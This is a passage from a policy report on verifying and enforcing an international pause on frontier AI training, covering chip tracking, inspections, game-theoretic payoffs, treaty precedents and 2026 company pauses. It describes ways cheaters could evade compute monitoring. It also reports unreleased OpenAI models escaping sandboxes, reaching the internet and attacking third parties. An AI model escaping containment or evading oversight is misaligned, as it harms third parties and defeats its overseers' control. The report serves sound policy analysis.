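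These estimates assume that the owner makes no effort to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They also note that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than researchers using public images can.

The limits in the proposals fall on both sides of this range. The table uses the example's chips and its 100 days.

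| Limit on training compute | Who proposes it | H100s needed to reach it | Power | Could satellites find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 operations, for improving an existing model | Draft agreement of November 2025 | 29 | 0.04 MW | No |
| 10^24, for a new model | Draft agreement of November 2025 | 290 | 0.4 MW | No |
| 10^25 | House bill of September 2026 | 2,900 | 4 MW | Probably not |
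| 10^27 | Two other treaty proposals | 290,000 | 380 MW | Yes, and hiding it would be difficult |

A developer willing to wait a year could manage with about a quarter as many chips. Satellites could therefore help enforce the loosest limits but would be of little use for the strict ones, which depend on knowing where the chips are.

There are also many large sites to check. Developers have announced more than 350 data centre projects above 100 MW since early 2021, according to Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026). Satellite images cannot show what the chips inside are doing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats such images as one of several ways of checking compliance with an AI agreement.

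### What inspectors could check inside

Scher and Thiergart rate dozens of possible checks. "High" means they know of no major technical obstacle, and "medium" means that fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining problems in a year. The lead times cover both design and introduction. The ratings and lead times assume that governments everywhere want the checks as urgently as the United States wanted security after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Scher and Thiergart made the ratings quickly and have low confidence in most of them.

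| Check | What it could establish | Feasibility | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips | Where owners say their chips are | High | Under 1 year |
| Counting chips on site | Whether the declared chips are there | High | Under 1 year |
| Informants and interviews | Whether a secret project exists | High | Under 1 year |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | That the groups cannot efficiently train one large model together | High | Under 1 year |
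| Power and network readings, compared with earlier ones | Whether chips are still doing what inspectors approved | High | Under 2 years |
| Chips that report their location | Roughly where each chip is | High | 2–4 years |
| Rerunning parts of declared work | Whether the owner described the work truthfully | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Chips that can only run models | That they are of little use for training | Medium | 1–4 years |
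| Tamper-proof monitors attached to chips | What the chips are doing, without showing inspectors the code | Medium | 2–5 years |

Most of the checks that are nearly ready concern where chips are. Checks on what chips are doing that don't require reading a company's code will generally take longer to develop. The main exception is a limit on the connections between chips. During training, chips have to keep exchanging large amounts of data about how to adjust the model's weights. To answer questions in text, a group of chips only has to send and receive words. Inspectors could therefore allow fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips and very slow ones between groups. Customers could still use a chatbot, but the groups would be very inefficient at training a large model together. However, services handling images or video might need faster connections, and better training methods might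 one day require chips to exchange less data.

Rerunning parts of a training run would give more detailed evidence. A company would record the run, and inspectors would repeat short segments in a separate data centre to see whether the results matched. Both governments would have to be confident that no chip in that data centre would leak secrets, and building the data centre could take years.

Inspectors would then add up the work they had confirmed and check whether the remaining chip time was enough for a forbidden run. But chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a company that declares a run of 10^25 operations may have performed 1.5 × 10^25. Unless inspectors can account for the difference, a dishonest company could claim that forbidden work was repetition.

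Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments could probably verify many agreements even if they had to start very soon, because inspectors with enough access, such as permission to read the code, can often do without sophisticated monitoring technology. Switching the chips off remains a reliable last resort, but it gives up the benefits of running existing models. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that checks designed today would withstand a superintelligent AI trying to defeat them.

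### Chips outside the monitored sites

None of these inspections works on a data centre that inspectors do not know about. Scher and Thiergart would therefore track chips rather than rely on finding secret data centres. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could track new chips from the time they are made.

The chips already sold are a bigger problem. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Another 1.1 million are in China, and 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or to owners Epoch has not identified. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for.

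A million chips would be enough for about seven training runs like Grok 4's. It is very unlikely that one government or company secretly holds them all, so a million is better treated as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A sales record can identify the chips' owner without showing where they are, so an inspector still has to go and count them.

Smuggling adds to the number of chips that investigators cannot trace. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that smugglers leave few formal records, so the methods that work for ordinary sales, such as following payments and shipping documents, may fail. The accusations against Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the centre of the Nvidia scandal, suggest that even a company with a public address can be a weak point. The total number of smuggled chips matters less, however, than how many one buyer collects. Hundreds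 of firms with a few chatbot servers each could not individually train a frontier model, but a government that gathered the same chips in one place might be able to.

Governments could legally stockpile chips before a moratorium began, and Barnett warns that a state expecting one might do so. He also warns that states may refuse to let rivals count the chips on military sites. Most of the world's AI computing capacity is still in relatively few large data centres, so chips are easier to count now than they may be later. Barnett proposes that governments encourage small customers to rent computing over the internet instead of buying chips, and that they require new chips to confirm their location in order to work.

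### Training without one large site

Developers can split a training run across several data centres, as Google has already done with versions of its Gemini model. Scher and Thiergart expect that governments would accept the extra cost of spreading large runs more widely, and use a 30% increase as an illustration. Each site would then be harder to recognise from above, and inspectors would have to monitor much smaller data centres.

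Spreading the work across sites also creates new risks for a cheat. More buildings need more staff, any of whom might inform on the project, and the sites must exchange data. Barnett suggests that internet providers could watch for suspicious traffic, though a capable government might disguise it. Frontier companies still publish research on training across multiple sites, so the number of sites that inspectors must watch will probably grow.

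A developer may not need a large training run, since a finished model can get better results by reasoning for longer. Barnett points out that a model may need 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If extra reasoning made an existing model dangerous, inspectors would have to watch the much smaller clusters that can run it. But if the reasoning took a great deal of computing power, it would need large clusters, which inspectors would already be monitoring.

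Open-weight models are a more immediate problem. They are only a few months behind the frontier, and anyone who has downloaded one can build on it. The weights of the largest take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. In 100 days, 29 chips could reach the November 2025 draft's limit on improving existing models (see the table of limits). Satellites could not find so few chips, so enforcing that limit would depend on informants and on tracking even small numbers of chips. A moratorium that began tomorrow could stop companies from publishing better weights, but not from improving the ones already published.

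### What governments could not undo

Barnett lists 15 ways governments might lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how hard each would be to reverse. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wrote the November 2025 draft agreement, and he assumes a system much like the one in that draft.

| How hard to reverse | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Training becomes more efficient; new methods or longer reasoning make training limits less useful; someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model; someone releases one; an AI system that can survive without human help spreads by itself |
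| Difficult | Governments lose track of existing chips; governments lose track of new chip production; training across many sites improves; research restrictions fail; society comes to depend on AI; relations between the great powers change |
| Reversible | Someone defeats the monitoring of chips; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspections; states fail to deter or punish violations |

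The items in the top row concern knowledge and software, which people can copy. A government cannot make researchers forget a better training method, though it can readmit inspectors it has expelled. It also could not prove to a rival that it had deleted a model, because developers routinely save many copies of the weights during training and nobody has a reliable way to show that none remains. Barnett therefore thinks governments should prevent dangerous models from being trained. He defines "catastrophically dangerous" broadly, to include models that could substantially help someone build a more dangerous one.

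Three of the four reversible items are political, which is encouraging for supporters of a moratorium who currently lack political support. But if a government changes its mind in five years, the technical conditions may have changed too. Some of the items also make others worse. For instance, as training becomes more efficient, each chip that governments lose track of can be used for more forbidden training.

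The ratings are Barnett's judgements, without probabilities or dates. He admits that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or which model would make control impossible, and concludes from this that governments should act early. That reasoning could justify acting at almost any time, so a government cannot use it to judge how urgent the matter is. It is more persuasive for the steps he recommends now, such as tracking chips and requiring companies to report what their models can do, because these would be a relatively small burden if the danger turned out to be smaller than he fears.

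### Why the warning time shrinks

The longer both countries keep adding chips during a pause, the less warning inspectors get of a secret restart. *Agreements Have a Clock* calculates how much the warning time shrinks.

In the main example, the leading country is six months ahead. Its rival makes 81% of its initial progress by learning from the leader's advances. If the leader stops and the rival carries on, there is less and less left to learn, so the rival needs 12 months to catch up rather than six. That time falls the longer the rival waits before cheating, because the model assumes that computing power doubles every six months during the pause. (The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.)

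| Month of the pause when cheating starts | Months until the rival catches up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 10.3 |
| 12 | 8.6 |
| 18 | 7.1 |
| 24 | 5.7 |

An inspection system that takes ten months to find a secret project would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

The model then asks whether each country would prefer to keep the agreement. It gives a country 2.5 points if both comply, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and its rival does not respond in time. Inspectors who catch a cheat in time turn the 3.2 into 1.0, because the other country resumes development as well. Cheating stops paying when the chance of being caught in time reaches

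(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 32%.

As the warning time shrinks, inspectors need to work faster to keep the chance at 32%, and faster inspection costs more. In the example, the cost exceeds what either country gains from the agreement once the warning time falls below 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause.

This date depends heavily on the assumptions. The agreement could last at least 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much, but could not start if it cost twice as much. A one-month delay in responding to a discovery brings the date forward to month 14.8, and chips that double every three months bring it forward to month 10.9. If both countries commit to doing equal safety research, and inspectors also check this, that delays it to month 25.5. A rival that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader can catch up in 4.4 months, which is too soon for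 an agreement at the original cost of monitoring.

The points are illustrative, so 18.9 months is not a forecast for a real treaty. The model also treats being overtaken as decisive, although in its example the leader resumes when the 36-month pause ends and still reaches the most advanced level first. If a temporary lead is worth little, cheating is less worrying than the model implies.

A 32% chance of detection is also a low standard. It would make cheating unprofitable in the example, but a country that cheated anyway would escape detection 68% of the time. By the model's formula, cutting that to 10% at the start of the pause would take more than three times as much monitoring as either country would pay for. Governments that agreed to a moratorium because they feared extinction would presumably pay more than those in the model, but they would also want a higher chance of detection.

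The basic mechanism is more convincing than the dates. Countries could keep the warning time from shrinking by freezing the number of chips that can train models. A five-year pause would probably require such a freeze.

### How long detection would last

Chips are only part of the problem, because developers also learn to train equally capable models with less computing power. Scher and Thiergart use a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed falls by a factor of about 3 each year. Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60. At a factor of 3, the 80-fold gap between the Grok 4 run and the smaller run would close in four years, since 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81. The table shows how soon different numbers of H100s could train a model as capable as Grok 4 in a 100-day run. It includes factors of 6 and 16 to cover the middle of the range.

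| Yearly fall in compute needed | 100,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 1,800 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 4 months | 29 months | 4 years |
| Factor of 6 | 2–3 months | 18 months | About 2½ years |
| Factor of 16 | 2 months | 12 months | About 1½ years |
| Factor of 60 | 1 month | 8 months | About 1 year |

These times assume that the rate stays constant and that new methods work as well in small runs as in large ones. They also start from a model released in 2025. Starting instead from the frontier run described earlier, at 1.3 × 10^27 operations, would give inspectors about ten more months at a factor of 3 and about four more at a factor of 16. All these times are estimates of when a hidden site could match an existing model. Going far beyond that model, which a moratorium is mainly meant to prevent, would take longer.

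A ban on research might slow the decline in the computing power needed to reach a given capability. If it reduced the yearly factor from 3 to 1.5, 10,000 chips would need more than six years instead of 29 months to match Grok 4. Nobody knows whether a ban could achieve that, and much of the research needs so few chips that inspectors would have trouble finding it.

Outsiders would probably notice a frontier training run today if its owner made no special effort to hide it. At factors of 3 to 16, that should remain true for one to two and a half years after a halt. A government that could conceal 100,000 chips might need only a few months before it could train unnoticed. Enforcing a moratorium against such a government would depend on inspectors having counted its chips before the moratorium began. Better training methods would be of little use to a country that cannot secretly obtain 10,000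 chips, at least until a few hundred are enough for a frontier run.

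## Whether governments and companies would keep to a moratorium

An inspector who finds a secret training run can only report it. Governments and companies also have to want a moratorium enough to obey it and to respond when others break it. Koonin argues that self-interest would prevent this, because a country that broke the agreement would gain too much. The strength of his argument depends on how much a country could gain by developing frontier AI while others held back.

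### Two small games

Suppose two rival countries each choose whether to pause frontier training or race, without knowing what the other will do. The table shows illustrative payoffs for one country from each choice, and the rival faces the same payoffs.

| | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 | 0 |
| Race, first game | 4 | 1 |
| Race, second game | 2 | 1 |

In the first game, racing is better whatever the rival does. A country that races gets 4 points instead of 3 if its rival pauses, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by pausing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't solve it, because a country certain its rival will pause still does better by racing. Pausing becomes the better choice only if racing is penalized. Sanctions would have to take away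 more than 1 point if they always followed racing, or more than 2 if they followed only half the time.

In the second game, racing alone pays only 2, because a country that wins by rushing may cause an accident that hurts it too. If the rival pauses with probability p, pausing is worth 3p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Pausing is better when

3p > 1 + p, which means p > 50%.

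A country in this game wants to pause if it thinks its rival probably will, so verification may be enough. But two countries that distrust each other will still race. The trust they need rises quickly with the payoff from racing alone. If that payoff is 2.5, each country has to be 67% sure the other will pause, and if it is 2.9, each has to be 91% sure. Above 3, the game becomes the same as the first one.

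Verification can also help in the first game if inspectors are accurate, and fast enough for the other country to respond in time, because that country's return to racing then acts as the penalty, as in *Agreements Have a Clock*. With the payoffs here, cheating would leave a country worse off than complying once the chance of being caught in time passed (4 − 3) / (4 − 1), or about 33%.

### Which game each side sees

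People who expect a moratorium to collapse are mostly thinking of the first game. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's, with the rival's weighted by the intensity of the rivalry. A country that pauses while its rival advances becomes less secure, so both countries cut their safety work to the minimum. But the formula has no term for accidents, so pausing alone could hardly have made a country more secure by this measure.

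*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) does account for the harm from a disaster and still predicts a race. It describes a "suicide region" in which a country expects to lose by deploying human-level AI first, but to lose even more if a rival deploys it first. The paper argues that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work in this region because they don't change the payoffs. But a country that was sure its rival would wait could also wait and avoid the loss. That sounds more like the second game, played by countries that can't reassure each other.

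Supporters of a moratorium tend to see the second game. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a leading and a lagging country that can each race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe for everyone. Depending on the size of the lead, the value of winning, the cost of a catastrophe and the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, they find four possible situations:

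- Both countries pause, because each fears a catastrophe more than it wants to win.
- Both race, which is most likely when they are nearly level.
- Both would rather pause together than race together, but each fears that the other will take advantage.
- The leader pauses and the laggard races, hoping to overtake it.

The third situation is essentially the second game. Roussel and colleagues drew the 15% figure from surveys of AI researchers. If the prize for racing alone is worth 4, that risk reduces it to 3.4 before counting any damage. With the other payoffs fixed, the value of racing alone falls below 3 if the damage counts as a loss of more than about 2.7 points, and falls to 2 if it counts as a loss of about 9.3. To be in the second game, a government has to think catastrophe would be much worse than losing the race, but it doesn't have to think catastrophe is likely.

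Roussel and colleagues concede that there is little room for a moratorium now, but argue that it is growing as people take the danger more seriously. They cite polling in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. This is evidence of what voters think, but heads of government would decide whether to race. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the prohibition the paper defends. It also treats a pause as removing all risk, which overstates the benefit of pausing because existing models would keep running.

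*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models how verification could affect a country's decision to defect from a moratorium. Mutual restraint is given a value of 1, and the value of defecting depends on the first defector's chance of winning the race that follows. Fast detection might bring that chance close to 50%, while slow detection would let the defector build a lead. If winning is worth 2, losing is worth nothing and the race has a 20% chance of ending in disaster for both countries, then defecting under fast detection is worth 0.8 × 2 × 50% = 0.8, which is less than restraint. If slow detection raised the chance of winning to 70%, defecting would be worth 1.12, which is more than restraint.

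American leaders talk as if they were in the first game. In his New Indian Express column *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, the policy specialist Aditya Sinha quotes President Trump saying "Whoever wins AI, wins" and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead. Sinha points out that these remarks correspond to the maximum value of winning in Roussel and colleagues' model, which leaves the least room for agreement.

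One government that will race whatever others do is enough to spoil a moratorium. If the payoffs of the first game apply to the United States, it will race. China should then race too, even if it would gladly have paused alongside the United States, because its payoff is 1 from racing and 0 from pausing alone.

### What countries have done before

No court can penalize a great power that decides to race to develop frontier AI. States have still kept many agreements to restrain themselves, though they have broken others. Finke surveyed several of the agreements in the table for his study of how a moratorium might end.

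| Agreement | How countries behaved |
|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | The main naval powers limited their battleships; some broke the rules or their spirit, and Japan gave notice in 1934 |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons above ground; France and China stayed out and continued until 1974 and 1980 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Of 190 states, only North Korea has withdrawn |
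| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Nobody has withdrawn, but the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | The two superpowers limited their missile defences until the United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Nearly every country phased out most of the chemicals that destroy ozone |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Members had destroyed all declared stockpiles by 2023, but Syria used chemical weapons after joining |
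| New START (2010) | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty has since expired |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | The United States has left twice, and only 57 of 194 members had filed their 2025 climate plans seven months after the deadline |

Countries have kept to the Non-Proliferation Treaty better than the usual count of nuclear states suggests. That count adds four countries to the five recognised nuclear states, but only North Korea joined the treaty and then left to build a bomb. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it, and Finke notes that Israel is commonly believed to have had the bomb before the treaty existed. However, the treaty mainly restricted countries without nuclear weapons, while the five that had them kept them. A moratorium on frontier AI would restrict the leading countries most, so the treaty is better evidence of whether smaller countries would follow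 than of whether the United States and China would stop.

Three other agreements did restrain the leaders. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, both superpowers gave up a possible military advantage for 30 years, partly in technology they had not yet developed. It is probably the most encouraging precedent for a halt, although the United States could still leave when it decided the threat had changed. Under the Washington treaty, navies that could not build more battleships built more heavy cruisers instead, much as AI companies under a compute limit would put more effort into methods that need less training. New START's detailed inspections did not keep Russia in the treaty once relations broke down over Ukraine.

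The weapons treaties also differ in how well members could check on one another. Governments could detect atmospheric nuclear tests from a distance but had no reliable way to detect underground ones, so in 1963 they banned only the tests they could detect. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet programme lasted until President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, who watched members destroy their stocks, but they did not prevent Syria's chemical attacks. In how easily members could check compliance, a ban on frontier runs in giant data centres resembles the test ban, while a ban on research with a few dozen chips is closer to the biological convention.

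Most armies also considered gas and germs clumsy weapons, which made them easier to give up. Few governments think that about AI, so the economics of the climate agreements may be a better guide. The Montreal Protocol succeeded with relatively few producers, workable substitutes for the banned chemicals, and restrictions on trade with countries that stayed out. The Paris Agreement covers fuels that each member's whole economy uses, lets members choose their own targets, and imposes no penalty for missing them. Frontier AI has few producers, like the banned chemicals, but widespread demand, like the fuels. A pause that let everyone keep running today's models would offer a partial substitute, and the proposals to deny chips to non-members would restrict trade as the Montreal Protocol did.

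Ozone depletion was slow enough that governments could start with a 1985 convention that committed them mainly to research, then agree on binding cuts two years later. Finke thinks AI is developing too fast to follow that order and would impose the limits first.

Fear made the nuclear agreements easier. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 would lead to nuclear war at one in three or more, and the test ban followed within ten months. Finke argues that such beliefs led states to accept inspections they would otherwise have resented. In terms of the two games, leaders had concluded that winning a nuclear race was worth less than they had thought. No comparable event has yet changed leaders' minds about AI.

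### Amodei's ladder and the two governments

In an essay of September 2026, Amodei tried to change some minds without waiting for a disaster. He proposed three steps: embedded evaluators inside every frontier company, coordination among companies and governments in democracies, and then coordination with authoritarian states. He thought that delaying critically capable models by even a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

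The last step draws on his ranking of international agreements, which runs from a ban on uses such as AI-assisted bioweapons, to a speed limit on AI that improves itself, to a full pause. Each agreement requires a government to give up more than the one before, which raises what it could gain by cheating. Neither government wants terrorists to have a new pathogen, so they may already be in the second game when it comes to banning such uses.

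Amodei's own proposals for US law come closest to the speed limit rung. Sinha reports that Amodei models the speed limit on SALT, the talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their nuclear missiles in the 1970s. Sinha objects that satellites could count missile silos, but a data centre where a model helps to train its successor looks the same from outside as one where a model answers users' questions. Embedded evaluators could see the difference. But a speed limit with China would require each government to trust the evaluators in the other's companies, and so far the idea of embedding evaluators has extended only to American companies.

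Sinha also sees a tension in asking the United States to slow down while widening its lead. According to The Indian Express, Amodei wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft of models, and action against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of a better one. Sinha places the essay in the fourth of Roussel and colleagues' situations, where the leader pauses and the laggard sprints. He argues that this situation ends when the laggard comes to fear a catastrophe, not when it loses its supply of chips. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the size of the lead also matters, so chip controls could still discourage a laggard that sees little chance of catching up. But the controls cannot make China trust the United States, and a pause requires trust in the second game.

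Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's state-run Global Times called the essay an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly.

Trump refused to slow down as well. According to Sinha, he called fear of AI a "hoax" within three days of the essay. On 29 September he and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for advanced AI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. Amodei has said that the accord calls for steps similar to his embedded evaluators. It is voluntary, is not legally binding and includes no commitment to develop AI more slowly. In the first game, a promise like this changes nothing, because a company that breaks it faces no penalty. It might help a little in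 the second if the auditors' reports gave rivals a reason to believe each other.

Talks with China went further than Trump's language suggests. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September that the two sides had discussed AI during trade consultations. Later that week, Trump and President Xi Jinping met at the White House and agreed on a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that they also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November.

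The two leaders discussed the subject again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The week before, Bessent had said that the meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the countries to share good practice on testing models before release, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported his announcement after the meeting that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In the Chinese account, reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi proposed that the two countries work together to keep AI under human control. It is unclear from press reports whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue.

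An understanding about military decisions belongs near the bottom of Amodei's ladder because it limits how armed forces use AI but does not restrict training. On the same day, Trump told the other Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle SI", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Bessent said that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes George Chen, a consultant, suggesting that the two sides may want to build trust by starting with something easy, such as farm trade. The leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December.

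The first agreement on the ladder doesn't have to be important. A working incident channel would give each government some practice in believing the other, and in the second game, changing what they believe is enough to change what both should do. But the talks have not yet tested either government, because neither has promised to give up anything it badly wants.

### The companies that paused

*Pacing the Frontier*, signed by employees of the frontier companies, had described the same problem in July. Every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, it observed, so the signatories asked for tools that would work for everyone. One signatory commented that this "works only if it is done internationally". Within six weeks, however, OpenAI slowed down on its own.

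| Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Further training of its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Further training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| OpenAI, September | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No end date announced |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

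Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI had moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its isolated environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cited early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. OpenAI stopped again in September when another model got limited access to the internet. A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its limits in internal tests.

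During its September pause in frontier model training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found software flaws that let them reach the live internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

OpenAI announced this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival that relied on OpenAI's announcements could have wrongly believed for three weeks that the pause still held. The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research had also found weaknesses in the company's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. In a binding halt, an unverified assurance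 like this would not satisfy a competitor, and would be even less likely to satisfy a foreign government.

Anthropic announced its delay on 30 November, along with a waiting period before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that the company will wait 14 days, although Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90. Acting alone, the company that argued hardest for slowing down accepted at most a quarter of the delay it would accept if its rivals had to wait too. This fits the second game, in which a company holds back more when it can count on others to do the same.

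### From weeks to years

The pauses are evidence against the simplest version of the first game, in which a company never gains by stopping. OpenAI stopped because its agents had escaped, which is a legal and commercial problem for the company that trained them. A company that races therefore bears some of the damage from an accident. But as Sinha points out, the agents in the July incident attacked third parties rather than OpenAI's customers, so the company did not bear all of it. If OpenAI stops only for as long as its own losses justify, it will stop for too short a time. David Sacks, a technology investor and prominent opponent of AI regulation, thinks that legal liability already gives companies enough reason to be careful. But liability would have to cover the worst outcomes to do that, and a company cannot pay damages that exceed what it is worth.

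The pauses also used up little of the American lead over China, which Finke puts at about seven months. Eleven days is about 5% of that, and six weeks about 20%. A five-year halt would be more than eight times as long as the lead. A company can therefore pause for weeks without deciding whether it trusts China, but no American government could impose a halt lasting years without deciding that. The race between American companies is closer, so a few weeks may matter more there. That makes the pauses a little more impressive, and a US law that bound all of those companies would remove much of the disadvantage of pausing.

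OpenAI and Anthropic also chose their own conditions for starting again. OpenAI needed to repair its defences, which it could do in days, and nobody outside the company had to agree that it had finished. Amodei says Anthropic would stop altogether if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He appears to mean this, but the company would make the judgement itself, with a great deal of money depending on the answer.

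Investors' reaction to a short halt is weak evidence of how they would react to a long one. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the delay, to $98.85, after dipping below their initial public offering price of $83 a few days earlier. One morning's trading cannot show why they rose, and investors may have liked Amodei's proposed law more than the delay. They were also buying shares in a company that still expected to train its next model in January. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its development of AI, even as Elon Musk, who runs it, endorsed Amodei's essay with the words "Dario is right". Musk did not name a policy he supported. Under a moratorium, xAI's investors would have to wait years for a return on money they had put in to speed up development.

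A binding halt therefore needs a rule that applies to rivals, outside checks, and a penalty, all of which the 2026 pauses lacked. A legislature can supply all three within one country, which turns the first game into something closer to the second for the companies there. The bills that Sanders and Casar introduced in September would do this for American developers, with prison terms as the penalty. Sanders had earlier called for a national moratorium on building data centres. That would let companies keep training at the sites they already have, but it would slow the growth in computing power that makes a long pause harder to police.

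Neither measure would bind China, and Congress could repeal either one. A five-year halt would have to last through at least one presidential election, and the United States has reversed its position on the Paris Agreement after each of the last three elections.

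## How sector rules work in health care, transport and the military

A government can regulate medical software or driverless cars without knowing what China will do, and American agencies have regulated both for years. Their record is the best guide to the approach that Ng, Obernolte and others favor over a moratorium. Weapons are different because the government both regulates and buys them, and because its rivals' weapons matter as much as its own. The table gives the American rules for all three.

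| | Medical software | Driverless cars | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who regulates | The FDA | The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) for the vehicle, states for permission to operate | The Defense Department, for its own weapons |
| What triggers the rules | The maker intends the software to diagnose, treat or prevent disease | The car goes on public roads | The weapon can select and attack targets without further action by an operator |
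| Evidence before use | Usually, similarity to a device already on sale | The maker's own certificate, plus whatever the state asks for | Tests and a review by senior officials |
| After a failure | Incident reports and recalls | Crash reports, recalls, fines, loss of a state permit | Internal investigation |
| What falls outside | General chatbots and some software for doctors | Federal law has no test of how well the software drives | Other countries' weapons, and software that only suggests targets |

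### When software counts as a medical device

The FDA can regulate software only if it meets the legal definition of a device, which depends mainly on what the maker intends people to use it for. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that Congress narrowed the definition in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Hospital administration software, patient records and programs that encourage a healthy lifestyle are not devices. Neither is software that advises doctors, if it meets four conditions that the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out:

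- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's notes or clinical guidelines.
- It gives its recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that nobody has to rely mainly on the software.

The hospital's diagnosis tool from the earlier example might therefore need no authorisation. It works from written notes and advises doctors, so it could meet the conditions if it also displayed the notes and guidelines behind each suggestion. It might still fail the last condition, because a doctor in an emergency department may have no time to check that material. If the company added a feature that analysed chest X-rays, that feature would count as a device even if it clearly displayed the basis for its results.

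In January 2026, the FDA issued guidance easing enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a doctor (National Law Review, *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health*, 2026). Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA did not ask for public comment first, which they call unusual for changes of this size. Such guidance is not legally binding, so a later commissioner could tighten it again about as easily.

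### What the evidence for a cleared device looks like

Once software counts as a device, the evidence required depends on its risk. Obernolte's pacemaker belongs in the highest of three classes, where the maker needs clinical evidence and the agency's approval before selling the device. Most AI devices are in the middle class and take a route called 510(k), after a section of the law. Their makers must show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market in its intended use, technology and test performance. A third route, De Novo, is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk.

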